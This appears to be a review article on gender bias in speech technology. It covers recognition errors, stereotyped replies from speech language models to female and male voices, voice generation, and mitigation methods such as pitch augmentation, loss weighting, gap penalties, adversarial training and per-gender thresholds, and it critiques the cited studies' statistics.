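| Speech recognition | Sikasote and colleagues, 2026 | SSA-HuBERT, Nyanja | 8.0 points in character error rate | Men |
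| Speech recognition | Mojarad and Tang, 2026 | Five recognisers, African American English | Significant only in some cases | Men |
| Speaker verification | Hutiri and Ding, 2022, on a 2013 competition | 12 systems, mobile recordings | Error rate 49% higher (relative) | Women |
| Speaker verification | Hutiri and Ding, 2022 | Two neural networks, VoxCeleb 1 | Above-average cost | All groups of women except Americans |
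| Speaker identification | Chen and colleagues, 2022 | Six systems, held "aah" | 3.67 points in accuracy | Men |
| Fake-speech detection | Fursule and colleagues, 2026 | WavLM detectors trained on everyone | 0.27 points in equal error rate on average | Varies |
| Emotion recognition | Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2024 | 96 models, six datasets | Small overall, up to about 0.29 in F1 for one emotion | Men slightly more often overall, but varies by emotion |
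| Parkinson's detection | Akhaddar and colleagues, 2026 | WavLM features, held "ah" | 0.29 in F1 | Men |

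## Do speech language models answer women and men differently because of their voices?

Several speech language models describe women and men in stereotyped terms, or suggest different hobbies to them, even when both voices say the same words. Other models show no such pattern, and the differences are small or inconsistent when the task is to answer an exam question or refuse a harmful request. Some models also infer the speaker's gender more from the topic than from the voice, and identify a man who talks about nurseries as a woman.

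### What a transcript removes

In older voice assistants, a speech recogniser typically turned the question into text, and a language model answered the text. If a woman and a man asked the same question in the same words and the recogniser transcribed both correctly, the language model received identical input. A woman could still get a worse answer because of transcription errors or because her words revealed her gender, but the language model didn't receive the sound of her voice. A speech language model does receive the sound, so pitch, resonance and voice quality can affect its reply.

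*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3n E4B on exam questions spoken in a female and a male voice. Each model gave the same answer to both voices more often when it transcribed the question first than when it answered directly from the sound.

Researchers test whether the sound of a voice matters by playing a model the same words in different voices. Synthetic speech lets them control the words exactly and avoid background noise, but many studies use only one or two synthetic voices per gender. Wei and colleagues used one female and one male voice, so their comparison can't separate the effect of gender from other differences between those two voices.

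Voice cloning copies a person's voice from a short recording and can then produce any sentence in that voice. This preserves accents, but the cloning software may work better for some speakers than for others. Real recordings avoid this problem, but few collections include many people saying the same sentences, and the speakers differ in more than gender.

### Adjectives and occupations

In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 1,370 clips, 970 real and 400 synthetic. They paired each clip of a man with one of a woman saying the same words, matched as closely as possible for accent, age and length. The models had to choose which of two terms better described the speaker. Twelve pairs of terms were adjectives, such as "logical" and "emotional", and 12 were occupations, such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant".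 The researchers asked each question in three wordings, so each model gave 49,320 answers about adjectives and as many about occupations.

The researchers measured stereotyping with a log odds ratio:

ln [(male terms for men × female terms for women) / (male terms for women × female terms for men)]

Here "male terms for men" is the number of times the model chose the stereotypically male term for a man, and the other counts are defined the same way. A value of zero means the speaker's gender made no difference. If a model chooses the stereotypically female occupation for 50% of men, a value of 0.63 means it does so for 65% of women.

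For comparison, the models also received the same words as text, introduced by a typical female or male name ("Mary says: ..."). The table gives the results for the four models in this comparison.

| Model | Occupations, voice | Occupations, text | Adjectives, voice | Adjectives, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
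| Qwen2-Audio | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Of the other four models, MERaLiON-1 had a value of 0.08 for both kinds of term, and Voxtral, MERaLiON-2 and LLaMA-Omni2 showed no significant stereotyping.

The significance tests treat all 49,320 answers as independent, although each clip accounts for 36 of them. If a model's 36 answers about each clip were perfectly correlated, the standard errors would be six times as large. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results would still be significant, but the small ones for GPT-4o Audio and MERaLiON-1 would not.

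On average, stereotyping was stronger with voice than with text, by 0.14 for occupations and 0.11 for adjectives. (The paper's main text swaps these two figures, but its table supports this order.) Voices had more influence than names in three of the four models. The exception was GPT-4o Audio, which stereotyped occupations much more from names than from voices. Gender may not be the only reason voices had more influence, because a name appears once, while a voice runs through the whole clip and may suggest other traits, such as confidence.

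Models that could identify a speaker's gender tended to stereotype more. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified it correctly 99% of the time, Voxtral 54% and LLaMA-Omni2 36%. This makes sense, because a model that cannot tell women from men has little basis for treating them differently. But the comparison covers only seven models, since GPT-4o Audio refused to name the speaker's gender, and the models differ in many other ways.

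Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the stereotypically female adjective for 61% of the clips with the highest F0 (the top eighth) and 47% of those with the lowest. Holtermann and colleagues then lowered the high voices in steps, from a median of 219 Hz towards 99 Hz. All the models chose female adjectives less often as the voices got lower, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's share fell to 47%. The speakers and their words stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the sound of the voice affects the answers.

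The experiment is weaker evidence about pitch alone. The software scaled all frequencies together, so the formants also fell by up to about half, while men's formants are only about a sixth lower than women's. The researchers also report no significant remaining difference between the lowered voices and the naturally low ones, but they tested each model at the step where the two matched best, which made that result likely.

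In another experiment, models received a woman's and a man's recording of the same words together and wrote a short profile of each speaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro used "authoritative" and "analytical" much more often for men, and "engaging" and "collaborative" much more often for women. The recordings differed only in voice, so presenting them together probably produces larger differences than a single user would encounter.

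### Hobbies, stories and job interviews

*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on open-ended tasks, which are closer to how people use voice assistants than choosing between two adjectives. It used real recordings of 91 actors, 48 men and 43 women, who had all spoken the same 12 neutral sentences in six emotions. The models had to suggest hobbies for the speaker, write a story about an imaginary person, profile a luxury shopper, cast an actor and assess a job candidate. A language model then extracted details such as hobbies and occupations from the replies. A human checked 2,280 of these details and agreed with 97% of them.

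For each type of detail, the score compares how often each answer went to women and to men:

score = 50 × the sum of |share among women − share among men| over all answers

Suppose a model suggests only hiking or cooking, and suggests hiking to 60% of men and 40% of women. The shares of men and women differ by 0.2 for each activity, so the score is 20. Identical replies to both groups would score 0, and replies with nothing in common would score 100. The table gives the average over the 12 models and the highest score of any model.

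| Task | Average score | Highest score | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hobbies | 14.0 | 45.9 (DeSTA) | 12 |
| Writing a story | 12.1 | 38.0 (Qwen2-Audio) | 12 |
| Profiling a shopper | 10.6 | 28.8 (DeSTA) | 12 |
| Casting an actor | 6.1 | 22.2 (DeSTA) | 12 |
| Assessing a job candidate | 1.9 | 7.1 (DeSTA) | 5 |

To test significance, the researchers randomly reassigned the gender labels among the actors 10,000 times and checked how often this produced a score as high as the real one. This accounts for each actor having supplied many clips.

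DeSTA suggested cooking, baking, yoga and meditation more often to women, and hiking, martial arts and musical instruments more often to men. By the formula, DeSTA's score of 46 means that the two groups' suggestions overlap by 54%, although the paper describes them as barely overlapping. A 54% overlap is still a large difference for people who said the same things.

These differences may be larger than they would be in normal use. A short neutral sentence reveals little about a person's interests, so a model asked to suggest a hobby has little besides the voice to base its answer on. In the story task, DeSTA more often made the main character a nurse, waitress or librarian after a woman's voice, and a mechanic or jazz musician after a man's. But the prompt also asked for the character's gender, so the model may have matched that to the speaker's and then given the character a stereotyped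 job.

The low scores for job candidates are not clear evidence of fairness either. Most models rated nearly everyone as moderately competent and worth average pay, and a model that gives everyone the same assessment scores 0. A real interview would give a model more reasons to distinguish between candidates, and possibly more room for bias.

In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) studied whether women and men get equally useful advice, and whether this depends on their accent. They cloned the voices of one woman and one man for each of six English accents. They used each voice to ask three models 40 questions, once fluently and once with hesitations, which gave 2,880 interactions. A language model with no information about the speakers rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

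The woman with an Eastern European accent got the least helpful answers, with an average rating of 3.15, compared with about 3.53 for the man with that accent. For American and southern British accents, the women got more helpful answers than the men, and the British woman had the highest average, 3.62. The answers were similarly polite for all accents. Low-rated answers were usually generic and short, with a median of 269 characters, compared with 517 for answers rated 4 or 5.

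The study used only one voice for each combination of accent and gender, so it can't separate the effect of being a woman with an Eastern European accent from the effect of that particular voice or its cloning. Ratings did not differ significantly between accents overall, and the paper reports no significance test of the gap between women and men. When 18 people compared answers directly, they found answers to the Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly less helpful than answers to the American accent. This supports an accent effect, but the analysis did not separate women's voices from men's.

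Answer quality also varied by model. Qwen3-Omni gave only four of the 879 answers rated 1 or 2, although it identified speakers' gender correctly 98% of the time. A model can therefore detect gender reliably and still give nearly everyone a useful answer.

### Why other studies find little difference

*Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent disadvantage for women or men. Its test, RedVox, uses harmful requests and stereotyped statements that volunteers recorded in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The researchers played the recordings to eight models and used a language model to grade the replies from safe to unsafe.

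Six of the eight models showed no significant difference between their replies to women and men. GPT-Realtime-2 gave worse replies to men, and Phi-4 gave worse replies to women. Both effects were small. If one randomly picked a GPT-Realtime-2 reply to a man and another to a woman, the reply to the man would be worse about 15 percentage points more often than the reply to the woman. For Phi-4, the reply to the woman would be worse about 14 points more often.

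Even these two results may not reflect different standards of safety. Across all the requests in the test, only 1.1% of GPT-Realtime-2's replies were clearly unsafe, but 9.9% were harmless only because it had misunderstood the request. Such replies score worse than a deliberate refusal, so the model may just have misunderstood men more often. The volunteers also recorded different requests. Some men's requests may have been harder to handle, and such differences could create a gap between women and men or hide one.

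Wei and colleagues also found that the speaker's gender mattered little. They tested nine models on multiple-choice exam questions in English, Chinese and Korean, and the language and the order of the options affected the answers more than the speaker's gender did. With an American accent, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 82% of the questions right in the male voice and 80% in the female one. With a Beijing accent, it got 63% right in the male voice and 67% in the female one. Reversing the order of the options lowered its accuracy by up to 6.75 points.

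Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from their different tasks. An exam question has one correct answer and a harmful request should be refused, whoever is speaking. A request for a hobby has no correct answer, so even a weak association between a voice and cooking can determine the reply. For example, Qwen2-Audio stereotyped adjectives and occupations, and its hobby suggestions for women and men differed by a score of 16.6, but RedVox found no significant gender difference in the safety of the model's replies.

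The measures also detect different things. A model that recommends yoga to women and martial arts to men gets a high score in VIBE, but RedVox would not count this as a problem because neither suggestion is unsafe. VIBE counts any difference between the groups, including ones that don't disadvantage anyone. Sending more men than women to the menswear department raises the score, just as suggesting domestic hobbies to more women than men does.

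Another weakness of multiple-choice tests is that models often prefer an option because of its position. In *When Voice Matters*, Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025) gave Qwen2-Audio 732 spoken prompts with three possible continuations: one stereotyped for the speaker's gender, one contrary to the stereotype and one irrelevant. The model tended to avoid the first option regardless of its content, and position preferences of this kind were stronger for female voices. The difference between female and male voices was small (Cramér's V of 0.06–0.10, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one), but it could still distort a gender comparison if the stereotyped answer does not appear equally often in each position. The researchers warn that trying only a few random orders may not remove the problem.

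### When the words outweigh the voice

All these experiments keep the words the same and change the voice. *Voice or Stereotype?* (Liu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) varied both. The researchers wrote first-person passages about stereotypically masculine, neutral or feminine topics in English, Spanish and Mandarin, without any words that revealed the speaker's gender. One female and one male synthetic voice per language read each passage, which gave 180 recordings. They asked five models to state the speaker's gender in one word.

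The table shows the percentage of speakers each model misgendered, taking the gender of the synthetic voice as correct. In a clash, a man's voice reads a feminine passage or a woman's voice reads a masculine one.

| Model | Words and voice agree | Neutral words | Clash, English | Clash, Spanish | Clash, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-audio | 2% | 29% | 100% | 85% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Live | 0% | 3% | 20% | 55% | 50% |
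| GLM-4-Voice | 36% | 48% | 55% | 44% | 75% |
| Kimi-Audio | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Step-Audio-2 | 3% | 27% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

All five models shifted towards the stereotype of the topic, but Liu and colleagues go too far in concluding that every model relies on the words and not the voice. The worst model, OpenAI's gpt-audio, misgendered about 90% of speakers across the three languages when words and voice clashed, and 2% when they agreed. However, Kimi-Audio made no errors in English or Spanish clashes, and Step-Audio-2 followed the voice 80% of the time in Spanish and Mandarin. GLM-4-Voice was wrong about half the time even with neutral passages, so it seems hardly able to tell the voices apart.

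Each clash percentage is based on only about 20 recordings, so differences of 5 or 10 points between languages mean little. The much larger difference between gpt-audio's results for matching and clashing passages can't be due to chance.

The paper treats gpt-audio as a version of GPT-4o Audio, the model that refused to name speakers' gender in Holtermann and colleagues' experiment. In this study, it answered in at least 161 of 180 cases. A safeguard against judging people by their voices may leave the model to rely on the topic when it does answer. The study did not test this, and the model still correctly identified the gender of 71% of speakers with neutral passages, so the voice had some influence.

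The same problem appeared when models summarised a passage in the third person and needed a pronoun for the speaker. In gpt-audio's English summaries, "she" was 55 percentage points more common for feminine topics than for masculine ones. If a man dictates notes about his work as a nurse, a summary could refer to him as "she" even though his voice is clearly male.

### When gender is relevant

Some replies have to take a person's gender into account. Translations into Spanish often need a masculine or feminine form, and an English summary usually needs "he" or "she". Spoken Mandarin uses *tā* for both, but the written characters differ, so a model that writes its answer still has to choose. For these choices, a speaker's voice is better evidence than the topic, because what people talk about does not determine their gender. Inferring gender from voice is still a guess, so the model should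 follow any preference the speaker has stated.

Choi, Seol and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic-Based Gender Differentiation in Speech-Aware Language Models*, built a test that separates appropriate from inappropriate uses of gender. It has 402 questions where gender should make no difference, such as requests for restaurant recommendations; 449 where one answer fits a stereotype; and 300 where the answer depends on gender, such as "What are my sex chromosomes?" They used four female and four male synthetic voices for every question, which gave 9,208 recordings, and tested six models of the LLaMA-Omni family.

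The answers to women and men mostly overlapped in all three categories, even for gender-dependent questions, where they should differ. The overlap for those questions was 0.83–0.94, where 1 means identical choices. In the second category, five of the six models significantly preferred stereotypically male answers, for female as well as male voices. This preference hardly changed when the researchers made the voices gender-neutral, so it is a bias in the models' answers rather than a response to the speaker's voice.

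Choi and colleagues see a paradox in models that ignore gender where it matters. A simpler explanation is that these models are poor at recognising gender, since a model from the same family identified it correctly only 36% of the time in Holtermann and colleagues' test. It is also debatable whether a model should answer a question about someone's chromosomes from their voice. When Choi and colleagues added the option "Cannot be determined", the largest model gave neutral replies to 63% of the gender-dependent questions. They treat this as part of the paradox, but admitting uncertainty seems better than guessing, and asking the speaker would be better than either.

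Holtermann and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in the United States, and 43.6% said they would avoid voice input if a chatbot inferred attributes such as gender or age from their voice and adjusted its replies. Women were more reluctant than men. The question covered every kind of adjustment, so people might object less to grammar that correctly matches their gender than to stereotyped advice.

### The voices that models produce

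A model that replies in speech also needs a voice, and the choice of voice can reinforce a stereotype. Developers often fix the voice in advance. Liu and colleagues tested whether the output voices of five models became more feminine or masculine depending on the topic, and found no reliable change in any of them. But three of the models can produce only one voice, so they could not have shown this bias. The other two generate their voices more flexibly, so their results are more informative.

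Bias is easier to see when a model chooses the voice itself. In *Speak Your Mind*, Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2025) describe a study by Puhach and colleagues of Bark, a speech generator that picks a voice when the user doesn't specify one. For certain prompts, including some about stereotyped professions, Bark picked voices of one gender more often than the other.

*Speak Your Mind* examines models that receive a few seconds of speech and continue it, ideally in the same voice. Regardless of the speaker, SpeechGPT always continued in a female voice and the basic version of SpiritLM in a male one. The expressive version of SpiritLM adapted its voice somewhat. Only VAE-GSLM reproduced clearly different speakers, though it produced speech for just 53% of the prompts.

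The researchers also used software to make some prompts breathy or creaky. The models mostly continued these prompts in an ordinary voice. This change was generally stronger for women's voices, although for creaky prompts the gender difference depended on the model. A woman who uses such a model to speak on her behalf could therefore lose more of what makes her voice distinctive than a man would. All the prompts used synthetic voices, so the study does not show how well the models preserve real speakers' natural breathiness or creak.

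The speaker's gender also affected the words generated, but only in VAE-GSLM. Its continuations for women and men differed in coherence, in how well they matched the prompt's mood, and in how competent and decisive they made the speaker seem. The other models mostly failed to reproduce the speaker's voice, so they may have retained too little of it for gender to affect the words they generated.

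## Which remedies narrow the gap?

Altering training recordings to imitate voices missing from the data cut a speech recogniser's errors on women by 7–10%, with almost no loss of accuracy for men. Giving the less common gender more weight in training narrowed the gap in emotion recognition but sometimes reduced accuracy. Removing gender information from a model is riskier, and in one comparison it more than doubled the gap. Using separate thresholds for women and men can make false alarms more equal, but it requires each speaker's gender to be recorded or predicted.

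### Choosing which voices to record

When training data includes too few women, the most direct remedy is to record more of them. Doing so halved fake-speech detectors' errors on women without making the detectors less accurate on men. Developers who can't afford new recordings can repeat the women's clips, which adds no new voices, or discard some of the men's, which leaves the model less data to learn from.

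In the master's thesis *Impact of Vocal Traits Distribution on Speech Applications’ Performance and Bias*, Almeida (2021) proposes choosing recordings by measured properties of the voice instead of by gender label. People who record speech for online platforms declare their own gender, and buyers of the recordings can't easily check it. The label also gives little information about an individual voice, so a dataset with equal numbers of women and men may still have very few low-voiced women or high-voiced men.

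Almeida started with eleven measurements, including F0, jitter, loudness and speaking rate, and averaged them over each speaker's recordings. Almeida excluded measurements that varied too much within a recording or between one person's recordings, and those that hardly differed between people. Almeida then built training sets of 100 and 200 hours that spread speakers more evenly across the range of a trait, and trained recognisers on them.

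Balancing by acoustic features instead of declared gender improved performance by two percentage points and reduced the gaps between genders and between age groups. F0 and the spectral centroid worked best. The spectral centroid is the average frequency of a sound, weighted by energy, and sounds with a high centroid seem bright to listeners.

Balancing the spectral centroid addresses a lack of variety within each gender, which equal numbers of women and men can't fix. But the gain is small, and chance in the choice of speakers could explain much of the two points. Garnerin and colleagues got error rates 1.7 points apart from two gender-balanced sets that differed only in their speakers. The spectral centroid also depends on the microphone and the phone line, so balancing it may have increased the variety of equipment as well as voices.

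### Simulating the missing voices

Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023), in *No Pitch Left Behind*, changed existing recordings instead of collecting new ones. Their program processes each training recording as follows:

1. It decides at random whether to alter the recording, and whether the result should sound female or male.
2. It measures F0 throughout the recording and finds the median.
3. It draws a new median from a bell curve, with a mean of 250 Hz and a standard deviation of 17 Hz for a female voice, or 140 and 20 Hz for a male one.
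4. It multiplies F0 throughout the recording by the new median divided by the old one.
5. If the gender changes, it also multiplies the formants by 1.2 for a female voice or 0.8 for a male one.

Suppose a man's median F0 is 125 Hz and the program randomly picks 250 Hz as the new median. It doubles his F0, so a phrase that ranged from 100 to 150 Hz now ranges from 200 to 300 Hz. It also raises the formants, moving one at 500 Hz to 600 Hz. To do this, it changes the speed of the sound, which scales every frequency, and then restores the duration and F0. The program makes new random choices on every pass through the data, so the recogniser is trained on the same sentence in several voices.

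The factor of 1.2 matches the average difference in vocal tract length, but Cartei and colleagues found that women's formants were 12% to 37% higher than men's, depending on the formant. The simulated women's vowels are therefore somewhat unnatural. Their F0 is also high compared with the roughly 200 Hz of women reading aloud, although people tend to raise their pitch when speaking to an audience.

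The training data were 504 hours of TED talks, about 70% of them by men. Fucci and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which recordings to alter. The "random" policy alters half of them and makes half of the altered ones female. The share of female-sounding recordings is then

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 40%

The "opposite" policy turns 70% of men's recordings into female voices and 30% of women's into male ones. The paper describes the result as an even split, but these probabilities give

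0.7 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 70%

so the policy seems to have reversed the imbalance instead of removing it.

The table gives word error rates (WERs) on two test sets. Vocal tract length perturbation is an older technique that stretches or compresses the frequencies of every voice by up to 10%, regardless of the speaker's gender.

| Training | 27 talks: women | 27 talks: men | 12 talks: women | 12 talks: men |
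|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration of voices | 8.51% | 10.79% | 8.72% | 6.59% |
| Vocal tract length perturbation | 8.61% | 11.03% | 9.04% | 7.61% |
| Random policy | 7.67% | 10.50% | 8.10% | 6.62% |
| Opposite policy | 7.70% | 10.59% | 8.40% | 7.02% |

The random policy cut women's errors by 9.9% in the larger set and 7.1% in the smaller one. It cut men's errors by 2.7% in the larger set and hardly changed them in the smaller one. The opposite policy raised men's errors by 6.5% in the smaller set, as one would expect if most of the training voices now sounded female.

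Improving recognition of women's speech did not always make the error rates more equal. The gap shrank from 2.1 to 1.5 points in the smaller set, but grew from 2.3 to 2.8 points in the larger one, where the recogniser already did better on women.

Fucci and colleagues then removed parts of the method. Removing the formant shift raised women's WER in the larger set from 7.67% to 7.98%. Also keeping each voice within its own gender's range raised it to 8.46%, almost as high as with no alteration. In the smaller set, this last change made no difference to women's WER but raised men's from 6.62% to 6.97%. The results from the larger set are therefore good evidence that imitating the missing gender matters, but those from the smaller set don't confirm this for women.

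Some of the largest gains were for voices with an unusual F0, such as men's voices at 200–220 Hz and women's at 270–280 Hz. This supports Almeida's argument that variety within each gender matters too.

Later work has used similar techniques. *Multimodal LLMs are not all you need for Pediatric Speech Language Pathology* (2026) describes models for children's speech disorders trained with added noise, oversampling and pitch shifts that depend on the speaker's gender. In *An Exhaustive Evaluation of TTS- and VC-based Data Augmentation for ASR* (2025), varying the duration of speech helped a recogniser more than varying its pitch, and adding artificially converted voices with altered pitch to real recordings brought no benefit. These results are based on error rates for all speakers together, so recognition of women's speech could still have improved.

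Changing a man's recording to sound like a woman keeps his words, accent and timing. The technique can therefore make up for a shortage of female voices, but not for other differences between the groups, such as the companies in the earnings-call study.

### Giving the rarer group more weight

Another approach leaves the recordings unchanged and gives more weight to errors on the rarer group. If women make up 12% of the data, multiplying each woman's error by 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3, gives the two groups equal influence. This addresses the problem of applying one rule to everyone, but it does much less when a model has too few examples, because giving 43 women more weight doesn't add any new voices to the data.

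In *EMO-Debias*, Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared 13 remedies for gender bias in emotion recognition, using podcasts and sentences spoken by actors. They skewed the training data so that each emotion had 20 times as many clips from one gender as from the other. In the podcasts, men supplied most of the angry, disgusted, happy and neutral clips, and women supplied most of the clips for the other emotions. The training data therefore combined a shortage of clips from one gender for each emotion with a misleading link between gender and emotion.

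The table gives results for models that used WavLM features. The F1 score is an average over all emotions. The gap is the difference between women and men in the share of clips the model recognises, combined across emotions as a root mean square.

| Remedy | Podcasts: F1 | Podcasts: gap | Actors: F1 | Actors: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Discarding clips to balance each emotion | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
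| Weighting the rarer gender | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Training on the worst-served group | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| The same, adjusted for group size | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial training | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On podcasts, weighting reduced the gap to 0.08, the same as training on balanced data, but the F1 score fell from 0.43 for the untreated model to 0.37. Lin, Chou and colleagues describe the two models' F1 scores as comparable, which is true for the actors but not for the podcasts. The F1 scores cover both genders together, so they don't show whether the model got worse for women or for men.

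Training on the worst-served group means reducing whichever group's average loss is highest at the time. (The loss is the measure of error that training reduces.) A neural network can learn a small group's training clips almost by heart and still fail on new people, so that group's loss looks lower than it should. The adjusted version corrects for this by minimising the largest value, over all groups, of

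average loss + C / √(number of clips in the group)

The researchers used C = 20 for podcasts, which adds 1 to the loss of a group of 400 clips and 0.2 to the loss of a group of 10,000. Training therefore focuses on the small group for longer. This adjustment narrowed the gap in both datasets but slightly lowered F1.

All the remedies in the table need gender labels for the training data. Lin, Chou and colleagues also tested five that don't, and recommend one that pulls together the model's representations of clips with the same emotion. It reduced the podcast gap only from 0.19 to 0.18. When they replaced WavLM with another self-supervised model, XLSR, the gap grew from 0.18 to 0.25, so the recommendation looks premature.

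### Penalising the gap itself

A model can also learn to reduce the gap directly. Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ERM-MinMaxGAP*, fine-tuned the speech language model Qwen2-Audio to recognise emotions in English, German and Japanese dialogue. For each language they calculate

gap = |average loss for women − average loss for men|

and train the model to minimise

average loss for everyone + λ × (largest gap of the three languages)²

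If the gaps in the three languages are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the penalty is λ × 0.3² = 0.09λ. Using the largest gap prevents small gaps in two languages from masking a large one in the third. Without the first term, a model could close the gap by getting worse for men.

The weight λ starts at zero and changes during training:

new λ = old λ + 0.5 × (gap on separate development data − 0.02)

The program keeps λ between 0 and 10. When the gap is 0.12, λ rises by 0.05. When the gap is below 0.02, λ falls, and training can give more weight to recognising emotions.

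The table gives weighted F1 scores and an average of four measures of the gender gap, all in percentage points. In one version the model received only the speech, and in the other it also received a correct transcript.

| Training | Speech only: F1 | Speech only: gap | With transcript: F1 | With transcript: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2-Audio | 34.9 | 5.51 | 34.6 | 4.44 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.5 | 4.97 | 56.1 | 3.42 |
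| Penalty with changing λ | 51.4 | 4.34 | 57.7 | 3.53 |
| Penalty with λ fixed at 1 | 32.7 | 3.74 | 47.6 | 2.94 |
| Penalty with λ fixed at 10 | 29.7 | 2.47 | 30.9 | 2.52 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty reduced the gap by 0.6 points with speech alone and slightly increased it with a transcript. The reductions the paper highlights, 0.1 and 1.4 points, come from a comparison with GPT-4o mini audio, a different model that the researchers had not fine-tuned. Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement over the original model.

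The method did not reliably protect the worst-served language either. With speech alone, the accuracy gap in German was 9.2 points, compared with 3.3 for the original model. The paper doesn't give results by language for ordinary fine-tuning, so the larger gap could come from the fine-tuning rather than the penalty.

The results also call for caution because training used a single random starting point. With 64 clips per batch, each combination of language and gender has about 11 clips, so the largest of three noisy gaps will usually be well above zero even if the model treats everyone equally. Women supplied 48% of the training clips, so the experiment provides little evidence about correcting a shortage of women's speech.

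In *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection*, Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila (2026) tested similar penalties on two fake-speech detectors, again with balanced training data. One detector, AASIST, works directly on the sound wave, and the other uses features from wav2vec 2.0. The penalty was proportional to the differences between women and men in false alarms (genuine speech flagged as fake) and in missed fakes. The table gives equal error rates (EERs).

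| Remedy | AASIST: women | AASIST: men | wav2vec: women | wav2vec: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 21.4% | 28.4% | 27.0% |
| Weighting groups by rarity | 27.8% | 23.9% | 31.1% | 29.5% |
| Penalty calculated on each batch | 30.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% | 25.4% |
| Penalty calculated on each full pass | 25.8% | 23.2% | 31.7% | 30.3% |
| Adversarial training | 22.5% | 19.3% | 34.0% | 33.7% |

The batch penalty improved the wav2vec detector for both genders and cut its gap from 1.5 to 0.5 points, but it made AASIST much worse. The researchers suspected that batches of 24 clips were too small to estimate error rates, so they also calculated the penalty over a full pass through the data. This reduced AASIST's gap from 3.6 to 2.5 points, but only because error rose for both genders and rose more for men.

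Weighting made both detectors worse, and the researchers conclude that it shouldn't be used unless there is a shortage to correct. But their weights also changed the balance between genuine and fake speech, which could have caused the decline.

### Removing gender information

If a model can't tell women from men, it seems that it can't treat them differently. Adversarial training tries to achieve this with a second network that guesses the speaker's gender from the model's internal representation. The main model then learns to minimise

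error on the task − λ × error of the gender guess

so it does well when it performs its task and the second network guesses badly.

In the emotion comparison, adversarial training raised the gap from 0.19 to 0.52 on podcasts and from 0.28 to 0.64 on the actors' speech. The models did assign each emotion to women and men about equally often after this training. But a model can label 10% of women's clips and 10% of men's clips as sad and still be right about all the men's clips and wrong about all the women's. Lin, Chou and colleagues suggest that removing gender information also disrupted what the models had learned about how emotions occur together.

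Adversarial training has had mixed results in fake speech detection. It gave the AASIST detector its lowest error for both women and men. With the wav2vec detector, it nearly closed the gap but raised both groups' errors by about 6 points. Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila think the method works when a few numbers in the representation carry most of the gender information and fails when many share it. Two detectors are too few to establish such a rule. The wav2vec detector's representation also held little gender information to remove, since a classifier could guess gender from it correctly only 53% of the time.

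Linear erasure removes gender information from a trained model without retraining it. Krishnan and colleagues used a method that makes the average representations for women and men equal while changing the representations as little as possible. A classifier that draws a straight boundary can then do no better than chance, but a more flexible one may still tell the groups apart. For example, if women's values were −1 and 1 and men's were all 0, the averages would be equal but the groups would still be easy to distinguish. In the early layers of the recognisers, a more flexible classifier still detected gender after erasure.

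Erasure did little harm to the accuracy of one of the two recognisers on audiobooks. On TIMIT, a set of short sentences in various American accents, erasure raised wav2vec 2.0's WER from 24.0% to 24.2% and HuBERT's from 19.2% to 21.6%. Krishnan and colleagues give error rates only for women and men together, so their experiment doesn't show whether erasure narrows the gap.

Removing gender information from a recogniser's representation might widen the gap. Attanasio and colleagues found that Whisper did relatively better on women in languages where its representation encoded gender more clearly. This is only a correlation, but information about the speaker's gender could plausibly help a recogniser. The same vowel has higher formants in a shorter vocal tract, so a formant at 600 Hz can indicate different vowels for a typical woman and a typical man. Without gender information, a recogniser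 may settle on a compromise that suits the more common group, as the single answer in the earlier example suited men.

Lin and colleagues write in their survey of fair speech technology that a developer can delete a gendered word from a text, but a recording mixes the speaker's identity with the words throughout, so attempts to remove one often damage the other. Erasing gender information makes most sense where gender should not affect the answer and the training labels contain a stereotype, as charisma ratings might. Even then, a model could learn the stereotype from other cues that correlate with gender.

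### Separate thresholds

A detector can also use a separate threshold for each gender, set after training. Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila used development data to find the threshold for each gender at which false alarms and misses were equal, then applied it to that gender's test recordings. This corrects for scores that run higher for one gender.

With a single threshold, AASIST's false-alarm rate was 7.8 percentage points higher for women than for men. Separate thresholds for women and men reduced the difference to 3.6 points for AASIST and from 5.4 to 1.4 points for the wav2vec detector. The paper reports these as reductions of 54–75%. The test fakes were made with different methods from those in the development data, which may be one reason some of the gap remained.

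The researchers say that this did not reduce accuracy, but they measured accuracy with the equal error rate (EER), which a change of threshold can't affect. For AASIST, the change widened the gap between women and men in the share of fakes caught from 0.7 to 3.5 points, although for the other detector it narrowed the gap from 3.4 to 1.5.

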